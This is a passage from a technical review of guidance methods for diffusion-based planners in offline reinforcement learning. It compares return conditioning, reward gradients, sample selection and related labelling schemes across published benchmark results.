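| p | Decision Diffuser | Diffuser | CQL | Behaviour cloning |
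|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.7 | 72.4 | 73.2 | 55.2 |
| 0.05 | 77.3 | 63.2 | 61.8 | 49.3 |
| 0.10 | 53.2 | 52.3 | 51.2 | 25.8 |
| 0.15 | 41.3 | 41.6 | 42.2 | 15.1 |

CQL learns a value function, and behaviour cloning imitates the recorded actions. Decision Diffuser keeps its lead at p = 0.05 but loses it at 0.10. At 0.15, the first three methods score within a point of one another, with standard errors of about 5.

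Ajay and colleagues attribute the decline to return conditioning, which can't distinguish a good action from a lucky one. The test doesn't isolate that cause. Random actions make the task harder for every method, and behaviour cloning, which uses no return label, lost the largest share of its success. Each method also learns from a different dataset at each value of p. Decision Diffuser did lose a larger share of its success (51%) than Diffuser and CQL (about 42%), which is consistent with a problem specific to return labels. A clearer test would use one dataset and compare raw return labels with labels that average out the luck.

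### Labels without luck

Paster and colleagues prove that a policy that imitates recordings with a given label can reliably achieve that label if and only if knowing the label doesn't change the probabilities of what the environment will do next. The return label of 2 fails this test because B succeeds 10% of the time overall but every time in the recordings with that label.

Their method, ESPER, builds labels that pass the test in three stages. First, one network sorts the recordings into clusters while another learns to predict each next state from the history and the cluster. The first network is trained to choose clusters that help predict the agent's actions but don't help the second network predict the next state. In the luck example, all recordings of A could form one cluster and all recordings of B another, with wins and losses together. Next, a return predictor learns the average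 return of each cluster. Finally, a policy trains with these averages as its labels.

Paster and colleagues compared each method's best performance on three tasks, scaled so that the highest possible average is 1. Ordinary return conditioning scored −0.02 on the gambling task, 0.80 on Connect Four against a random opponent and 0.57 on the number puzzle 2048. ESPER scored 1.00, 0.99 and 0.81. CQL matched ESPER on the gambling task but scored only 0.61 on Connect Four and 0.70 on 2048, so avoiding luck doesn't by itself explain ESPER's results.

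Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *Dichotomy of Control*, point out that two very different behaviours can have the same average return, so a policy conditioned on that average may blend them. ESPER also doesn't account for randomness in the reward itself. Yang and colleagues instead condition on a learned code z that describes the rest of a recording. Given the history, the current state and the action, z must contain no further information about the next reward or the next state. It can therefore record that the agent chose B, but not whether B gave a high reward.

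Limiting only the amount of information in z would not work as well, because a tight limit also removes information about the agent's actions and a loose one leaves in information about luck. Ajay and colleagues suggest conditioning Decision Diffuser on a learned description of future states to make it more robust to randomness, but this would help only if the description excludes information about luck.

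A code doesn't indicate whether the behaviour it represents is good, so the method learns that separately. A value function V(z) learns the average return of the recordings with each code, and a second network learns which codes are likely from the starting state. To act, the method draws many codes from the second network, and the policy follows the one with the highest value. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, one action returns 100 with probability 0.01 and another always returns 10. Their average returns are 1 and 10, so the method chooses the second action.

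Both methods use a learned estimate of return, which Decision Diffuser was designed to avoid. Like Diffuser's return predictor, these estimates don't rely on bootstrapping, but they can still be wrong for rare behaviour. Paster and colleagues and Yang and colleagues apply these labels to policies that choose actions directly. A diffusion planner would also need a label that leaves out luck. With such a label, its plans after B should win only about 10% of the time.

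### Conditioning on advantage

The advantage-based labels of Frans and colleagues also avoid rewarding lucky outcomes. In the luck example, the recorded policy earns 0.6 on average, so A has an advantage of 0.4 and B has one of −0.4. A gets the "good" label, and B doesn't get it even when it happens to win.

These labels also prevent impossible requests. Advantages average to zero over the recorded actions in any state, so every state in the data has at least one action with an advantage of zero or higher, which is labeled "good". This is true even in the dead end from which no recording earned more than 0.3. But the user can no longer request a particular return.

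| Label | Recordings of A | Recordings of B | Extra learned parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw return | 1 | 2 or 0 | None |
| ESPER's average return | 1 | 0.2 | Clusters, a next-state predictor and a return predictor |
| Yang and colleagues' code | A code worth 1 | A code worth 0.2 | The code, a test for luck, a prior and a value function |
| Frans and colleagues' advantage | Good | Bad | A value function |

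In the offline experiments, the labels depend on a learned value function. If the function overestimates an unfamiliar action, that action gets the wrong label, and guidance amplifies the mistake. But the function only labels recorded actions during training. The sampler never follows the function's gradient, as it would in reward-gradient guidance, so that gradient can't lead it to new actions on which the function is wrong.

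Frans and colleagues say their method can also work without explicitly learning a value function, for instance by amplifying a goal-conditioned policy. But a goal that a recorded agent reached by luck would still count as a success. Paster and colleagues' theorem applies to goals as well as returns, so this version offers less protection against lucky outcomes than using advantages does.

Ding, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CFG-Policy*, remove the return label altogether, although they are addressing a different problem, the loss of varied behaviour during reinforcement learning. They train two diffusion policies, one that explores and one that learns to earn reward, and combine their outputs at each denoising step:

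v = (1 − w) v_explore + w v_reward

Here w lies between 0 and 1, so the combination stays between the two policies instead of amplifying their difference. In simulated running tasks, the exploring policy stays fixed while the other learns, and only the learning policy acts in the final evaluation. On a four-legged robot, adding the exploring policy to an existing method, QSM, raised the average return from −24 to 1,425.

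QSM uses no target return, so users can't request an impossible one. Its learned critic is meant to estimate an action's average return, so a lucky win doesn't make B look better than A. The critic can still overestimate unfamiliar actions, but the policy keeps trying actions in the simulator, and the results can correct these errors. A planner that learns only from recordings can't correct its errors this way.

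## Which method plans better in controlled comparisons

The first evidence that conditioning beats reward gradients came from the Decision Diffuser paper. On D4RL's nine locomotion datasets, Ajay and colleagues reported an average score of 81.8 for Decision Diffuser and 75.3 for Diffuser. But the two planners differ in more than their guidance method. Decision Diffuser plans only states, gets its actions from an inverse dynamics model and halves the variance of the sampling noise. It also uses plans three times as long and five times as many noise levels. Any of these changes could account for the 6.5-point difference.

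### A closer test on Hopper

Ajay and colleagues also built CondDiffuser, which plans states and actions together, as Diffuser does, but conditions on a target return instead of following a gradient. Comparing it with Diffuser therefore comes closer to isolating the effect of the guidance method. The table shows Ajay and colleagues' results on three Hopper datasets. Its last column gives a second set of Diffuser scores listed by Lu and colleagues.

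| Dataset | Diffuser | CondDiffuser | Decision Diffuser | Diffuser, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-expert | 107.6 | 111.3 | 111.8 | 103.3 |
| Medium | 58.5 | 66.3 | 79.3 | 74.3 |
| Medium-replay | 96.8 | 76.5 | 100.0 | 93.6 |
| Average | 87.6 | 84.7 | 97.0 | 90.4 |

Ajay and colleagues point out that CondDiffuser beats Diffuser on two of the three datasets. But it loses on the third by more than the two gains combined, so its average is lower. With the second set of scores, CondDiffuser's 7.8-point lead on the medium data becomes an 8.0-point deficit. Diffuser's average over all nine locomotion datasets rises to 77.5, and Decision Diffuser's lead shrinks to 4.3 points.

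With either set of scores, replacing the gradient with conditioning lowers the Hopper average, and the remaining changes then raise it by 12.3 points. This suggests that Decision Diffuser's advantage on Hopper comes mainly from planning states separately from actions. The evidence is limited, though, because it covers one simulated robot and the CondDiffuser scores have no standard errors.

Locomotion may also be a poor test of planning. DQL, a diffusion policy trained with a learned Q-function, generates only the current action and averages 87.9 on these datasets, more than any diffusion planner that Lu and colleagues list. They suggest that mazes and object manipulation require lookahead but running faster requires little.

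### Sampling with selection

Lu and colleagues trained more than 6,000 diffusion models to find out which parts of a planner matter. They first searched for the best combination of parts, then changed one part at a time. Their best planner, Diffusion Veteran, generates states with one model and infers actions with another. The state model is a Transformer, a network in which each time step of a plan can use information directly from every other. The planned states can be several time steps apart, a spacing called the *planning stride*. With a stride of 15, the same number of states covers 15 times as much time as with a stride of 1.

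This planner draws 50 plans from the unguided model, scores them with a learned critic and executes the first action of the best one. It uses neither reward gradients nor return conditioning. Like Diffuser's return predictor, the critic learns by regression on recorded returns, but it trains on clean trajectories because it scores only finished plans.

Suppose a fraction q of the unguided plans are good and the critic always recognises them. The probability of finding at least one good plan among N is

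1 − (1 − q)^N

If 10% of the unguided model's plans are good, 50 independently sampled plans have a 99.5% chance of including at least one good one. That chance falls to 64% if 2% are good and to 5% if 0.1% are good. Selection therefore depends on the unguided model producing good plans reasonably often.

Selecting among N samples also limits the damage from a faulty critic. A plan must appear among the samples to be executed, so selection can make it at most N times as likely as it was under the unguided model, whereas an exponential tilt has no such limit. With 50 samples, a plan through a wall that the unguided model generates one time in a million is executed at most 50 times in a million, however highly the critic scores it.

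### Results with the rest of the planner unchanged

Lu and colleagues then replaced selection with each kind of guidance, and with no guidance. They tuned the strength of the reward gradient for each task, and tuned both the target and the strength of the conditioning. For the first three task groups below, each entry is the method's best average among the strides they tried. The Adroit results use a single stride.

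| Tasks | Selection | Reward gradient | Return conditioning | No guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 83.8 | 62.3 | 88.6 | 64.5 |
| AntMaze | 83.2 | 71.3 | 57.1 | 68.3 |
| Maze2D | 163.6 | 127.3 | 93.5 | 58.8 |
| Adroit | 69.5 | 62.0 | 67.7 | 60.9 |

Each kind of guidance leads by a large margin on some tasks, although Lu and colleagues call the two comparable. Return-conditioned guidance leads by 26 points on Kitchen and 6 on Adroit, while reward-gradient guidance leads by 14 on AntMaze and 34 on Maze2D. On Kitchen, Adroit and AntMaze, the same method leads at every stride.

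Each kind of guidance also scores below unguided sampling on one task group. On Kitchen, gradient guidance scores lower than unguided sampling when the planned states are one step apart (a stride of 1), but higher at strides of 2 and 4. On AntMaze, return conditioning scores lower than unguided sampling at all four strides.

This may be because conditioning uses one fixed target. Lu and colleagues subtract 1 for every time step in the mazes, so states near the goal have the highest returns. If a robot starts far away and the planner is conditioned on such a return, the target corresponds to a plan that starts near the goal.

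Maze2D tests guidance more directly in Diffusion Veteran than in Diffuser's experiments, where the planner set the last state to the goal. Diffusion Veteran's published algorithm fixes only the first state, so the unguided model has no information about where to go. Both kinds of guidance perform considerably better than the unguided model.

The gradient's lead on Maze2D depends on using one stride for all three mazes. On the large maze, conditioning scored 15.1, 29.6, 174.6 and 42.0 as the stride increased from 1 to 25. If each method could use its best stride in each maze, conditioning would average 147.4 and the gradient 127.3. But choosing the best stride for each maze favours the more erratic method, because it picks out lucky results. The published standard errors can't show whether conditioning's higher average is luck, because they reflect variation between test episodes and not between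 training runs.

Ki, Oh and colleagues (2025) reimplemented Diffusion Veteran in *Prior-Guided Diffusion Planning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* and trained it five times on each dataset. With selection, it averaged 74.8 on Kitchen, 9 points below the original. Because results can vary this much between implementations, conditioning's 5-point lead over selection on Kitchen is uncertain, but its 26-point lead over the gradient is too large to dismiss in the same way.

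Steering the same trained model with every method removes this source of variation. A network trained with label dropping would allow this, because a return predictor could steer its unlabelled predictions, while its labelled ones could be used for conditioning. *Optimization and Generation in Aerodynamics Inverse Design* compares several approximations to the exponential tilt on a shared pretrained planner, with separate tuning for each.

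### How much the unguided model contributes

On Adroit, the unguided model earns 88% of the best method's score, largely because of the datasets. On the four expert datasets, the unguided model, which only imitates the data, already averages 105.5, so steering can add little. On the four datasets that mix demonstrations with imitation data, it averages 16.3 and the best method only 23.8. Steering helps there too, but no method does well on most of these tasks.

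AntMaze shows even more clearly why a planner's total score is a poor measure of its guidance. Diffusion Veteran scores 68.3 without guidance, while the published scores for Diffuser and Decision Diffuser, each with its own guidance, are 13.3 and 3.0. The network, the stride and how actions are chosen evidently matter more on this task than the difference between the two kinds of guidance. On Kitchen, Lu and colleagues' best average with selection fell from 83.8 to 32.0 when they replaced the Transformer with a U-Net, the type of network that both earlier planners use.

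Their comparison of guidance methods leaves out the locomotion tasks on which the original claim for conditioning was based. Ki and colleagues vary how many plans their version of Diffusion Veteran draws on those tasks. The single-plan setting gives an approximate unguided baseline, because there are no other plans to select from.

| Plans drawn | Locomotion | Kitchen | AntMaze | Maze2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
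| 1 | 60.2 | 52.9 | 71.0 | 39.7 |
| 5 | 80.4 | 71.4 | 79.1 | 125.4 |
| 10 | 81.2 | 75.5 | 79.0 | 141.9 |
| 50 | 83.0 | 74.8 | 79.9 | 158.5 |
| 500 | 83.8 | 67.2 | 75.0 | 164.2 |

The locomotion baseline of 60.2 probably reflects some reward information, because training on those tasks weights examples by advantage. Even so, choosing among five plans adds 20 points. Most of the gain from selection comes from the first few candidates on every task group except Maze2D, where unguided plans rarely head for the goal and sampling more plans keeps improving the score.

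Drawing more plans can also make performance worse. On one of the medium AntMaze datasets, the score rises from 66.6 with one plan to 86.4 with five, then falls to 62.2 with 500. Ki and colleagues attribute such declines to unrealistic plans whose value the critic overestimates. A larger sample contains more of these plans and raises the limit on how much selection can amplify a mistake. Selection therefore has the same weakness as reward gradients, but the number of plans limits its effect.

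### Does selection need near-optimal data?

Selection came first on every task group except Kitchen. Lu and colleagues suggest that selection beats guidance when the dataset contains many near-optimal trajectories. Their plots of the recorded returns show many near the maximum in Maze2D and AntMaze, but mostly lower ones in Kitchen.

The idea fits the formula for finding a good plan, but the evidence for it is weak. The AntMaze plot leaves out every failed run, so it overstates how good the data are. Three task groups are also too few to separate data quality from the other differences between maze and kitchen tasks.

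A comparison within Kitchen doesn't support the idea. Only one of its two datasets contains complete solutions, so if the idea were right, selection would do relatively better on that one. Instead, conditioning leads selection by similar margins on both, 4.6 and 5.0 points. This holds whichever of the two conflicting descriptions of the datasets is right.

Adroit looks more favourable at first. The table splits the results by type of data.

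| Adroit data | Selection | Reward gradient | Return conditioning | No guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 115.4 | 107.4 | 111.7 | 105.5 |
| Demonstrations and imitation | 23.6 | 16.6 | 23.8 | 16.3 |

Selection leads conditioning on the expert data and ties with it on the rest, as the explanation predicts. But the lead comes from one task, hammering, where selection scores 125.8 and conditioning 106.7. On the other three expert datasets, conditioning averages slightly higher, at 113.3 against 111.9. A better test would keep the task fixed and vary the proportion of near-optimal trajectories in its dataset.

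### The price of tuning and the price of sampling

Selection needs much more computation per action than conditioning or reward-gradient guidance. With 50 plans and 20 denoising steps, Lu and colleagues' planner evaluates its denoising network 1,000 times. Conditioning needs 40 evaluations because it makes two predictions at each step. Reward-gradient guidance needs 20, plus 20 gradients of the return predictor. A graphics processor can generate the 50 plans in parallel, so selection doesn't have to take 50 times as long as unguided sampling, but it still uses more hardware or time than guidance.

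But selection has no guidance strength or target return to tune. Its critic, which scores clean plans, also needs fewer training steps. Lu and colleagues used 200,000 steps for critics of clean plans and a million for critics of noisy ones.

They searched 35 settings per task for Decision Diffuser, or 280 across the eight Adroit datasets. It averaged 71.2, compared with 69.5 for selection and 58.9 for their version of Diffuser. Reporting the best of 35 noisy results tends to overstate a method's performance, so the 1.7-point lead over selection may not be real. The 12-point lead over Diffuser is harder to attribute to this bias, but those two planners differ in more than their guidance.

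An offline planner is meant to avoid new trials, so the number of settings tested may matter more than the computing time. Selection still requires some testing because its results depend on the stride. On AntMaze, it averaged 57.8, 29.6, 79.4 and 83.2 at strides of 1, 5, 15 and 25, respectively. It did worse than no guidance at the first two strides, so a user who chose the stride badly would have lost more than selection could gain.

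### Learning where to start

Ki and colleagues propose Prior Guidance, a way to get the benefit of selecting among several plans while generating only one. It learns which starting noise leads to good plans and leaves the denoising process unchanged.

It relies on deterministic sampling, in which the starting noise x completely determines the finished plan g(x). An ordinary planner draws x from a standard Gaussian. Prior Guidance trains a network to output a different Gaussian for each current state, with mean m and standard deviation s for every entry of the noise. The training objective is the expected value of the finished plan minus a penalty, with weight λ, for moving away from the standard Gaussian:

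E[V(g(x))] − λ Σ [log s + (1 + m²)/(2s²) − ½]

The sum runs over the entries of the noise. The penalty is zero when m = 0 and s = 1, and it grows without limit as s approaches zero, so the network can't put all its probability on one starting point whose value the critic overestimates.

Computing the gradient of V(g(x)) would require working backwards through every denoising step. To avoid this, Ki and colleagues train another network to predict the finished plan's value directly from x, and use that prediction in the objective. This shortcut barely reduced performance, but the method then depends on two learned value estimates that could be wrong, and on a penalty weight that they searched over six values.

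If deterministic sampling is exactly reversible, penalising a change in the starting noise is equivalent to penalising the same change in the distribution of plans. The method's objective is therefore similar to that of the exponential tilt, but with a limited choice of distributions. With only 20 denoising steps, sampling is only approximately reversible.

### Adding value when choosing the action

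An and Zhou (2026), in *DPDP*, leave the planning stage of Diffusion Veteran as it is and steer the step that turns a plan into an action. Several actions may lead to roughly the same next state, and an ordinary inverse dynamics model favours whichever was most common in the recordings. DPDP favours the one that a value-trained diffusion policy prefers:

p(a) ∝ p_plan(a) × (p_value(a) / p_data(a))^w

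Here p_plan is the inverse dynamics model's distribution over actions for reaching the planned state, p_value is the value-trained policy, p_data is the recorded behaviour in the current state, and w sets the strength. Suppose two actions are equally likely to reach the planned state. The recorded agent chose the first action 80% of the time, but the value-trained policy chooses it 30% of the time. With w = 1, DPDP also chooses it 30% of the time.

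One version of DPDP combines the three models while denoising the action:

ε̂ = ε_plan + w (ε_value − ε_data)

This has the form of classifier-free guidance, but the added term comes from a learned value function and uses no target return. Adding scores at each noise level is inexact, as it was when Decision Diffuser combined labels, so this version makes a small correction after each denoising step. The other version runs faster because it fine-tunes the inverse dynamics model toward the same actions.

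The next table lists scores for both methods and the earlier planners. Ki et al. and An and Zhou took the Diffuser and Decision Diffuser scores from earlier publications, so the fair comparisons are between each new method and the selection planner that the same researchers trained.

| Planner | Locomotion | Kitchen | AntMaze | Maze2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuser | 77.5 | 54.1 | 13.3 | 119.5 |
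| Decision Diffuser | 81.8 | 61.0 | 3.0 | – |
| Selection, Lu and colleagues | 83.5 | 83.8 | 83.2 | 163.6 |
| Selection, Ki and colleagues | 83.0 | 74.8 | 79.9 | 158.5 |
| Prior Guidance | 84.6 | 81.3 | 83.4 | 164.6 |
| Selection, An and Zhou | 83.4 | – | 81.2 | 159.5 |
| DPDP, combined while denoising | 84.5 | – | 82.4 | 168.9 |
| DPDP, fine-tuned | 84.3 | – | 85.7 | 167.4 |

Prior Guidance beats its own selection baseline on all four task groups, by between 1.6 and 6.5 points. Against the original Diffusion Veteran, its gains are about a point or less, and it loses on Kitchen. Its main advantage over Diffusion Veteran is that it performs about as well with one plan instead of 50. Its Kitchen score is also below the 88.6 that Lu and colleagues got from return conditioning.

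DPDP improves on its baseline in every group, although one dataset accounts for almost three quarters of the fine-tuned version's gain on AntMaze. On locomotion, the value-trained policy scores 88.8 without any plan, higher than either version of DPDP. In the mazes, the policy and the planner do about equally well alone and better together.

### Planning around hidden conditions

The best plan may depend on something the robot can't observe, such as a changing wind. Neither a better return predictor nor a better target would solve this problem. *Ada-Diffuser* (Feng, Ge and colleagues, 2026) estimates the hidden factor from a short stretch of states and actions, then conditions the plan on the estimate.

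Feng and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, four consecutive observations are enough to identify the hidden factor, up to a reversible relabelling. One of the four lies in the future, so the planner has to predict it. The planner partly denoises the next steps using a first guess at the hidden factor, revises the guess using the result, and then finishes denoising.

On a simulated running task with a wind that changes at every step, Ada-Diffuser earned a return of −73.5. Without its estimate of this hidden factor, the return fell to −103.5. On standard tasks with no deliberately hidden factor, Feng and colleagues report that Ada-Diffuser performed comparably to or better than their baselines, including Diffuser and Decision Diffuser. The wind experiment suggests that much of the benefit comes from better information about the environment, which could help a planner with either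 kind of guidance.
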